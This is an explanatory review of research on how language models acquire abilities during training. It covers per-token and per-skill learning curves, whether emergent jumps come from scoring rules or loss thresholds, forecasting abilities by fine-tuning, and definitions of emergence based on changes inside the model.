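The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers, and covered 5,000 digits from 1,250 answers. For comparison, clustering the ordinary per-example losses largely recovered the four digit positions, but did not separate the digits that required carrying a 1 from those that did not. In the best group from that clustering, 51.4% of digits involved a carry, which is about what chance would give, since with random numbers a 1 carries into the tens column 45% of the time and into the hundreds column 49.5% of the time. In the best POLCA group, 97.3% of digits involved a carry.

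Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted "hidden breakthroughs". For each curve, they found the step of greatest acceleration by comparing the change over the next 100 steps with the change over the previous 100. A group had a hidden breakthrough if this step came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already levelled off. 35.5% of the POLCA groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

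### Testing the method

The 97.3% figure is the best result from many groups. POLCA clusters tokens again for each direction, so it had up to 50 chances to produce a good group, while the ordinary losses were clustered only once. The researchers also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on this arithmetic task, which probably inflates the figure further.

Two comparisons suggest that extra chances do not explain the whole advantage. When the researchers divided the loss among 50 individual weights instead of POLCA's directions, carries made up 79.2% of the best group. When they kept POLCA's directions but clustered a different quantity, based on the squared slope, carries made up 66.4%. Even POLCA's second- and third-best groups had higher shares, at 94.6% and 90.3%.

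However, randomly chosen directions did almost as well, and their best group reached 90.2%. So most of the improvement over ordinary loss seems to come from splitting the loss by direction, and choosing particular directions seems to add little. The researchers could recognise the best group only because they already knew which digits involved a carry.

The choice of directions matters much more for the hidden breakthroughs. With random directions, only 3.1% of groups had one. For an average direction, the filter that removes tokens with rising curves discarded almost half of all tokens. But the filter alone can't create late breakthroughs, because they would then have been common with random directions too.

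The choice of directions might still create these breakthroughs. If the loss surface curves sharply along some direction late in training, the weights may also tend to move along it late, so a late breakthrough would partly result from how the researchers picked the direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that the breakthroughs are not directly tied to the steps at which they sampled the directions, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

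The definition of a breakthrough is also lenient. Even a gently bending curve has a moment of greatest acceleration, so the 35.5% measures how often that moment comes late, not how abrupt the change is. Several published curves do look abrupt, but an improvement along one direction can coincide with a setback along another, leaving the model's predictions unchanged. A stronger test would stop the weights from moving along one direction and check whether the model still learned to carry.

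The researchers then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter language model trained on English Wikipedia. They started with 30 directions and kept 26. For 22 of these, at least one group of tokens fitted a simple grammatical description, based on the parts of speech of the token and the three before it. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. This group's curve along one direction changed suddenly, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

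Along another direction, two groups moved in opposite ways. One contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". The other contained similar-looking phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. The model may have been learning to tell the two apart, with progress on one temporarily reducing its accuracy on the other.

This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic result because nobody has a list of the correct skills for Wikipedia text to check against. A description counted as simple if one or two parts of speech at each position covered at least 70% of the group. Applying the same rule to random groups of tokens would show how hard it is to meet. The researchers also refined the descriptions by hand.

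POLCA would be hard to use on large models because it needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation to find the curvature of the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that directions requiring less computation could replace the ones they used with little effect on the quality of the groups. Their comparison supports this for finding carries, but random directions, which require the least computation, miss nearly all the late breakthroughs that the method was meant to find.

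### Grammar, where gains and setbacks coincide

Grammar falls between arithmetic, where the divisions are obvious, and unsupervised clustering. Linguists have long built sets of test sentences that differ in only one respect. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, used such sentences to follow how models learn subject–verb agreement. They tested models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

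Some sentences contained an "attractor", a second noun between the subject and the verb. For example, in "the athlete near the bikes is", the plural "bikes" might lead a model to predict "are". Average accuracy across all sentence types barely improved until somewhere between steps 256 and 512, then rose gradually in the smaller models and faster in the larger ones.

Accuracy changed very differently across the sentence types. At first the models almost always preferred "is", the more common word, so they got nearly every singular sentence right and nearly every plural one wrong. Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on plural sentences without a singular attractor and fell sharply on singular sentences with a plural attractor. Later, it improved on all types.

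Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models relied first on how common each verb form was, then on the noun just before the verb, and only later on more of the sentence. The middle stage explains why a gain and a setback arrived together, because a model that matches the verb to the noun just before it will get "the athletes are" right and "the athlete near the bikes is" wrong. The average stayed flat partly because of these opposite effects.

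The scoring rule may exaggerate how abrupt these changes were, because a small shift in the model's preference between "is" and "are" can change the result on many sentences at once. The study was also exploratory and covered only one grammatical rule in English.

### A million tokens in five training runs

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, changing the starting weights and the order of the text. They recorded the loss on each of a million unseen tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly.

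Many of these changes recurred in every run. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to those of 99.93% of other tokens, partly because some tokens are always harder to predict than others. A more direct measure is when each token was learned. The logarithm of the step at which a token's loss had fallen halfway from chance to its minimum had a correlation of 0.84 between runs, so the timing did not depend mainly on the starting weights or on which text the model had just read.

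A token's frequency explained 76% of the variation in when the model learned it, with common tokens learned first. This fits the quantization model's assumption that networks learn frequently useful skills before rarely useful ones. The gains were therefore staggered, as they were in addition, but spread over far more examples.

Chang and colleagues argue that some kinds of learning depend on what the model has learned before. If a sudden gain recurs at the same point whatever the order of the text, something about the model must have changed by then to make it possible. That change could be a skill the model learned earlier, but the delayed, sudden gains in Saxe and colleagues' networks did not depend on one.

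The model also got worse at predicting some tokens during training. The researchers picked out 269 tokens that the model predicted very well by the end, despite large rises in loss along the way. For 92% of them, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits before recovering, so the probability of the correct token temporarily fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value. Such a rise can happen without the model getting worse overall, because a better estimate of what usually follows a phrase can lower the probability of an unusual word that follows it in one particular text.

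A falling loss is also an imperfect sign of learning. Some tokens that were unlikely given the previous four tokens reached their lowest loss in the first 1,000 steps, when the model was mostly predicting common words, and even that loss was barely better than chance. Chang and colleagues show that sudden changes are common but do not report how much of the total improvement came from them.

### Rebuilding the whole curve from single tokens

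A later study tried to account for the whole loss curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a test set:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ / (1 + exp(λ(t − τ)))

Here ℓ_after is the final level, Δ is the size of the drop, τ is its midpoint and λ is its sharpness. This is the same logistic shape as in the ten-skill calculation, except that the size and sharpness can differ from token to token. Δ can also be negative, for tokens whose loss rises.

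The average of the fitted curves closely matched the real loss. The midpoints were spread very unevenly, with many early ones and a long tail of late ones. The researchers then gave every token's drop the same average shape, keeping only the differences in timing, and this still reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. They got similar results when comparing models trained on different amounts of data, and models of different sizes up to 6 billion parameters.

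This is good evidence that gains on real text are staggered, and that their timing largely determines the shape of the loss curve. The evidence that each gain is abrupt is weaker. An S-shaped curve with a low λ declines gradually, and replacing individual drops with an average one would work just as well if all the drops were broad, as long as their breadth did not depend on their timing. Wang and colleagues show raw losses that drop sharply, but they selected those examples for their strong signal. They describe the S-shape as a simple way to extract the main drop from noisy data, not as an exact law.

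They also sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the drops in loss had similar shapes in every group. This is closer to the domino model, in which every skill takes equally long to learn, than to the parallel model of Nam and colleagues. The comparison is only rough, because a single token may depend on several skills.

An experiment with artificial data tested the role of timing more directly by training a transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The transformer learned the short expressions first and the long ones last. Its average loss fell in a nearly straight line, similar to the ramp in the ten-skill calculation, instead of following the power law seen with real text.

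Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to speed up training. They found texts containing many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and showed a model more of these texts from step 2,000 onwards. Its loss on the test set fell 11% faster. The estimated times are therefore useful in practice, but the speedup doesn't show that the loss on these texts falls suddenly, because choosing texts on which the loss is about to fall could also help if it fell gradually.

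### Do models learn skills in the same order?

Single tokens are hard to interpret as abilities. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 91 small tasks, including copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and doing multi-step arithmetic. Of these, 38 combined simpler tasks, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each.

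The "implicit curriculum hypothesis" holds that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills coming before the combinations that depend on them. The researchers who proposed it tested it by recording when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Copying came first, followed by tasks such as changing the case of letters, then changing word forms, then translation. Most of the tasks that combined skills came late.

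The evidence that simple skills come first is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. Those three all involved giving the first letter of a word or phrase. The test of the simple skill may have been harder than it looked, in which case the order reflects the tests as well as the skills.

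The agreement between models also depended on how the researchers defined learning. When they recorded the time at which a model reached 80% of its own best score, instead of 80% accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.50. Liu and colleagues reasonably object to this definition because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task. But with the 80% accuracy threshold, tasks that a model never mastered tied for last place, so models can appear to agree about the order simply because they fail at the same tasks.

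The researchers also looked for signs of the order inside the models. For each task, they averaged a model's activations over prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted a combined task's accuracy throughout training from the accuracy curves of tasks with similar activations. On average, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This suggests that tasks with similar internal representations develop in similar ways. However, the method could not give advance warning of a new ability, because it needs prompts the model already answers correctly.

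None of this shows that the skills arrived abruptly. A skill that improves steadily also crosses 80% at some point, and with so few checkpoints, a rapid gain would be hard to tell from a moderately slow one. Liu and colleagues say they were interested in the order of the gains, not their sharpness.

### Cases of gradual learning

Some abilities do seem to develop gradually. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked how well a probe could read a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 and 10 from language models' representations of it. The probe's accuracy rose smoothly from the start of training, as did a second measure of the same structure. The paper attributes this to the variety of ordinary text, which continually gives a model a little evidence about numbers.

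The same paper reports smooth improvement in transformers trained only to add nine-digit numbers. This is consistent with Nanda and Lieberum's result, because overall accuracy can rise smoothly while separate digits improve one after another. With three-digit numbers, the outcome depended on the starting weights. In one run, accuracy on new sums jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but in another it never rose above chance.

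Models can also learn grammar gradually. Chang and colleagues cite work by Evanson and colleagues in which most grammatical abilities improved in parallel from the beginning of training.

Abrupt and gradual changes can also occur within one model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes probes trained to distinguish between paired sentences. When the sentences differed in a single word that changed their moral or emotional meaning, the probe's accuracy jumped from chance to its plateau between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. When the difference depended on several words or on grammar, accuracy rose gradually. The probes may be partly responsible for this contrast, because they read an average of the activations over the whole sentence. Averaging discards word order, so the probes are better suited to detecting single words.

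The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Timing of the gains | Shape of each gain |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in addition | Staggered | Abrupt |
| Ten skip trigrams | Simultaneous | Abrupt |
| POLCA groups | Staggered | Often abrupt along one direction, smoother in ordinary loss |
| Subject–verb agreement | Gains and setbacks together, then general improvement | Abrupt at first |
| Single tokens in text | Staggered | Often abrupt, but the share is unknown |
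| 91 small tasks | Staggered | Not tested |
| Number representations | Simultaneous, from the start | Smooth |

The meaning of "abrupt" varies between rows because it depends on how often researchers saved checkpoints. In Chang and colleagues' five runs, checkpoints were 100 steps apart at the beginning and 25,000 steps apart at the end. A late change that looks sudden could therefore have taken 25,000 steps, a fortieth of the run.

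## Would better measurement of outputs be enough?

Researchers found most of the separate gains described so far from models' predictions alone, although POLCA also needed the weights. This suggests that they may not need to study a model's internals to settle questions about emergence. Users and safety testers care about what a model can do, and outputs show that directly. If sudden jumps are mostly a product of crude scoring, better scoring will remove them. If abilities follow the loss, developers can predict them from it. If some abilities still start suddenly, training a smaller model further on one task (fine-tuning) may give advance warning.

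### How steady progress can look abrupt

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, questioned the jumps that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right, which happens with probability

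p^L = exp(−L × loss per token)

The table works this out for answers of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Between the first two rows, the model's errors fall from five to two, and its accuracy rises by 11 percentage points. Between the last two rows, errors fall by only one and a half, but accuracy rises by 49 points.

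Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half its tokens right would answer about one question in 1,000 correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it would have a 91% chance of scoring zero and seeming to lack the ability. Large gaps between model sizes, like the one in the GPT-3 series, can also make a rise look sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, and found that performance improved steadily with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly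 geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

They next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. At most five of its 39 main scoring rules showed signs of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, over 92% of cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two rules. A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

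Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image models. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar jump in transformers that classified handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a sequence was right.

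These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allow that some may be real. They also assume in their formula that p rises smoothly, which is the point in dispute. In Nanda and Lieberum's addition models, the loss on each digit dropped abruptly during training, and exact-match scoring cannot explain that.

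The jump in fully correct answers still matters when the score for each token rises smoothly. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so a model that goes from getting 11% of programs fully correct to 60% is much more useful in practice. The formula mainly helps here with forecasting, because a researcher who tracks p can predict the rise in fully correct answers before it happens.

### Abilities made of several parts

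The same multiplication can apply to the skills behind an answer. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training data contained only four of the eight combinations, and they tested whether the models could draw the others.

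In one test, the model had to draw a small blue triangle, which differed from every training image in at least two properties. The researchers used three classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size of each drawing. The average of the three accuracies rose smoothly, but their product stayed low and then rose suddenly. The model had learned shape and size early but kept drawing the triangle in the wrong colour until about the 40th pass through the data.

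Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for how long such combinations take. If a model has probability p of learning each component at any step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all n components by step t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, this gives the following times.

| Number of components | Step at which P reaches 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
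| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes 219 steps for a single component and about 300 for ten or a hundred. So in this model the complex ability arrives later but doesn't rise any faster. It looks sharper mainly because the rise is short compared with the long wait before it, and the difference is large on the logarithmic axis of a typical scaling plot. Reaching 90% takes 22 times as many steps as reaching 10% for one component, but only 1.8 times as many for a hundred.

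Schaeffer and colleagues use nearly the same arithmetic as Okawa and colleagues, but they think the product distorts smooth progress. Okawa and colleagues instead think the average is misleading, because a model that draws small red triangles cannot yet draw a small blue one. The right measure depends on whether the question is about the combination or its parts. In both cases, measuring the parts separately explains the jump without examining the model's internals, and in Okawa and colleagues' experiment it also identified colour as the bottleneck.

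The drawing task had three known components, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models. A test on photographs of faces only partly reproduced the pattern.

### Abilities that start at a particular loss

If the scoring rule caused every jump, a graded score would make all of them disappear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some remained. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 runs of smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same text. All the models used the same tokeniser and architecture.

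They tested the models on six kinds of task, each in both languages.

| Task | English test | Chinese test | When scores began to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | From the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | From the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | From the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | From the start |
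| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Below a loss of about 2.2 |

Checkpoints with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of model size. When the researchers plotted scores against computation, the models followed different curves on most tasks. On the exam questions and word problems, all three models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

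Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models lack it above a certain loss and have it below that loss. This explains why the model size at which an ability appears can vary. For a fixed amount of data, each loss corresponds to one model size, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size. But a smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more data.

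To check whether the thresholds came from the scoring rule, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. Both measures still showed a turning point at about the same loss. The Brier score improved before then, but they argue that this improvement is misleading. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75 (lower is better). A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without connecting questions to answers, and only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

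They make the same objection to the LaMDA result. If they have correctly guessed how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks, so the smooth curves mostly show smaller models approaching chance.

A falling loss on the correct answer can also mislead, because the wrong answers may become more likely at the same time. For instance, a model might learn that the answer to a certain kind of question is usually a place name without learning which place is correct. A graded score therefore has to compare the correct answer with the wrong ones.

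Du and colleagues' results support using loss as a guide to ability and contradict the view that every threshold comes from the metric. The evidence is stronger for exam questions than for word problems. The researchers scored word problems only by exact match, so the p^L argument could still explain part of the delay on them. RACE uses a multiple-choice format similar to that of the exam questions, yet performance on it improved from the start, so the format does not seem to explain the exam threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from difficulty.

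*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also concludes that graded scoring smooths out some jumps but not all. One source of the remaining jumps is chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition and tested on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seed split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. A scaling curve with one model per size can therefore look smooth or abrupt depending on which group each model falls into.

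The average loss predicts performance this well even though it hides many separate gains. A likely reason is that models trained on the same text learn things in a similar order, as Liu and colleagues found with their 91 small tasks, so the loss indicates how far along that order a model has come. But researchers can use the loss to predict a particular gain only if they already know the loss at which it appears. Du and colleagues could not have known from a loss of 2.2 that word problems were about to improve until they had tested a model that had passed that point.

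### Forecasting by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict such a threshold before any model had reached it. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. Fine-tuning on more examples made it appear in even weaker models.

They described a model's score as flat until the loss reaches a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

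score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here A is the slope and B the score from guessing. They then assumed that the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

and estimated k, α and C from small models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. To predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain.

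The test used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a series of open models, on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The researchers fitted the formula only to models with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They also left out the better checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first models to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much computation as the models used for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

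This is probably the best evidence that tests of outputs can give advance warning of an ability, but an error of 0.1 nats could correspond to a large difference in model size. For APPS, a difficult programming test on which all LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained the larger LLaMA 2 models that would test this forecast.

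The method also requires someone to choose a task in advance and collect examples of it. Snell and colleagues expect the method to work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Forecasts of this kind assume that two models with the same loss have the same abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "perplexity-capability correspondence", where perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The paper relies on this assumption to draw conclusions about large models from small ones. It does not test the assumption, but cites as evidence *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints.

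Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same data followed nearly the same curve relating the two losses, whatever their size or training settings. Even Mamba models, which have a very different architecture from transformers, fell close to it. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially.

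However, loss on the correct answer is not the same as ability. The relationship held just as well on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which the Mamba models never beat chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore show that equal loss on training text predicts equal loss on test answers, which is weaker than the conclusion Lourie and colleagues draw from it.

Some studies do measure ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss. Models of several sizes, trained with different ways of expanding a limited dataset, all fell on one curve, though differences on single benchmarks could cancel out in the average. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern on artificial recall tasks. Larger models learned the tasks from fewer examples, but models of different sizes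 learned them at about the same loss, with one exception among the smallest.

The clearest exceptions involve reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) examined looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. At equal loss, they did better than ordinary transformers on reasoning tasks, while performance on tasks that depend on memorised facts followed the loss closely. Repeating layers may help a model carry out multi-step calculations without helping it store more facts.

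Results are mixed for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), adding components kept lowering the loss, but beyond a certain size it made mathematical reasoning worse. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that errors on several kinds of task followed the loss closely, even when the models used a small share of their components. The studies used different tasks and models, so their results may differ because some of the reasoning was more demanding.

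The link between loss and task performance fails more often when models have different training data. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. At the same loss on a shared test text, the second version did better on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that openly available models with the same average loss on a task's own text could perform differently on the task, and suggests that some tokens matter more than others. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), changing the test text can also reverse which of two training datasets looks better.

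Loss can also fall within one series of models without much gain in accuracy. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that loss fell smoothly on every task it tested, while accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. The paper interprets this as a sign that lower loss need not bring factual knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the models had not yet reached Du and colleagues' threshold, which would produce the same pattern.

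Equal loss is therefore a good guide to equal ability for models of similar design trained on the same data, such as checkpoints of one run. It is much less reliable for comparing models from different developers.

### One power law, changing relationships

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) argues that the loss misses an important change even within one series of models. The loss of eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, fits a single power law almost perfectly. (Michaud and colleagues found that the largest model they tested departed from the trend, so the quality of the fit may depend on the text and the formula.) Amin then compared scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing what happens next, with scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across the Pythia models the correlation was −0.989, so models that did better on HellaSwag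 did worse on TruthfulQA. Among larger models from several other series, the correlation was above +0.78.

Amin calls this a change of phase and locates it at about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia. That estimate is very uncertain, and its range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion extends beyond the largest model in the series. The correlation of −0.989 across all eight models is also hard to reconcile with a reversal among the three or so largest. Much of the evidence for the positive phase comes from other series, with different data and designs. The correlation changed sign only for pairs of benchmarks that include TruthfulQA. The other benchmarks rose together at nearly every size, which suggests the effect concerns one unusual test more than abilities in general.

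Amin concludes that two models with identical loss can be in different phases. The Pythia comparison cannot establish this, because each model in it has a different loss. If the TruthfulQA score first fell and then rose as the loss went down, its relationship with the HellaSwag score would reverse even if the loss fully determined both scores. Wu and Lo found such U-shaped trends on hard questions. The comparison also covers only finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints from training.

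Amin found the effect in published benchmark scores, so even if it is real, it does not show that researchers need to look inside models to find it.

### Untested skills and unknown mechanisms

When researchers know which skill to look for, splitting the loss can answer many questions about emergence. With fresh test questions, frequent checkpoints and a score that compares right answers with wrong ones, they can establish whether a model improved, when, and how quickly, and whether a jump comes from the scoring rule. Some output measures can also be evidence of a change inside the model. One example is the in-context learning score, which measures how much earlier text helps a model predict later text.

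Someone still has to choose which skills to measure. *SuperValid* (2026), for example, builds a separate set of test texts for each domain and uses the loss on each set to predict ability in that domain. This gives more detail than one average but would miss an ability outside the chosen domains. Tracking the loss on every token avoids the need for a list of skills, but it can only reveal skills that the test text requires. Researchers would still have to work out what the tokens that improved together have in common.

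Scores also don't show how a model gets its answers. Testing it on new sums would distinguish a memorised table from a general method of addition, and arguably any difference in mechanism that matters must change the output for some input. But testers have to find that input, and they have no particular reason to try it unless they already suspect that the model has memorised its answers or behaves differently in rare situations.

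Snell and colleagues do not know whether their fine-tuning speeds up a change that the model would have undergone later or brings out an ability that it already has. The scores could look the same in both cases. The difference matters for a dangerous ability, because a few hundred examples might be enough to bring out an ability that is already present, even in a model that has failed every test for it.

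## Why judge a new capability by changes inside the model?

Snell and colleagues could not tell from test scores whether fine-tuning had created an ability or brought out one the model already had. Some researchers include a change inside the model in their definition of "emergence". Others define a capability as what a model can do, and treat its internals only as evidence. The two definitions lead to different conclusions less often than one might expect.

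### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues would call a capability "emergent" only if the model succeeds at the task and new coarse-grained representations inside the network are responsible for that success. A coarse-grained representation replaces many details with a few variables that still predict what the system will do.

Their example is a fluid. A complete description of the molecules in a gram of water would give three numbers for position and three for momentum for each of about 3 × 10²² molecules. Fluid dynamics ignores the individual molecules and uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Once an engineer knows the bulk quantities, the positions of single molecules add almost nothing to a prediction of the flow. The bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules, which in symbols means

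P(future | bulk quantities, molecules) ≈ P(future | bulk quantities)

In a language model, the weights and activations correspond to the molecules. Suppose a model adds numbers column by column. If its digits and carries were enough to predict its answers, including its mistakes, researchers could ignore the thousands of neurons underneath. Baeumel and colleagues partly tested this by pasting the units digit of one sum into another. The model often did not give the predicted answer, so the digit groups they found are not enough to predict its answers without the rest of the network.

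Krakauer and colleagues argue that outputs alone can never establish emergence in a trained system. Any large-scale order in a fluid comes from simple interactions, since nobody adjusts the water molecules one by one. Training, however, adjusts every weight in a model using text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge, so an impressive answer may only reflect that knowledge. Similarly, a pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic only because engineers gave it the functions it needs.

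### Five conditions, and no need for a jump

According to Krakauer and colleagues, at least one of five conditions should hold before anyone speaks of emergence.

- Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system reorganises rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation has its own description.
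- Compression: the model forms a compressed representation of its data and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the model finds a small set of elements, an internal "alphabet", from which it can build representations of many inputs.
- Generalisation: what the model acquires on one task helps it with different tasks.

Only criticality involves a sudden change. A model that formed a compressed representation gradually, over most of its training, could still meet the definition. A jump in performance is not enough to meet it. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that is useless until the final control loop is added and then works fully, but that does not make the improvement emergent. By contrast, Wei and colleagues look only at how performance changes with scale, so a jump of this kind between model sizes would meet their definition.

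OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, may be a case of emergence through compression. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in model size. But a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose legal moves. The disagreement also shows a gap in the definition, whose conditions set no minimum amount of compression even though compression is a matter of degree.

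The definition is also unclear about abilities that developers train for directly. Krakauer and colleagues write that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it in. Yet a small network trained only on addition could develop a compact general method, which would seem to satisfy the compression condition.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adopts their approach and turns it into three questions. Does a simple circuit track the ability? Does intervening on the circuit change the behaviour? Does the circuit screen off the weights? The survey reports that nobody has asked these questions about most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

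### Equal scores, different methods

Two models can get the same score in different ways, which is a reason to look inside them however one defines emergence. For example, two models could both score 100% on three-digit addition. One might store the answers to all million sums of two numbers between 0 and 999. The other might learn only 200 facts, the results of adding each pair of digits with and without a carry, and apply them column by column.

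*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) calls the second kind of achievement "principled understanding", in which a compact circuit connects facts the model would otherwise have to memorise. The paper cites grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to generalise, as an early sign that training can produce such a change.

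The two methods give different results on new inputs, such as ten-digit sums. Something similar happened with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how popular datasets contained shortcuts that let models answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Ordinary test questions contained the same shortcuts as the training data, so researchers had to design new examples to expose this.

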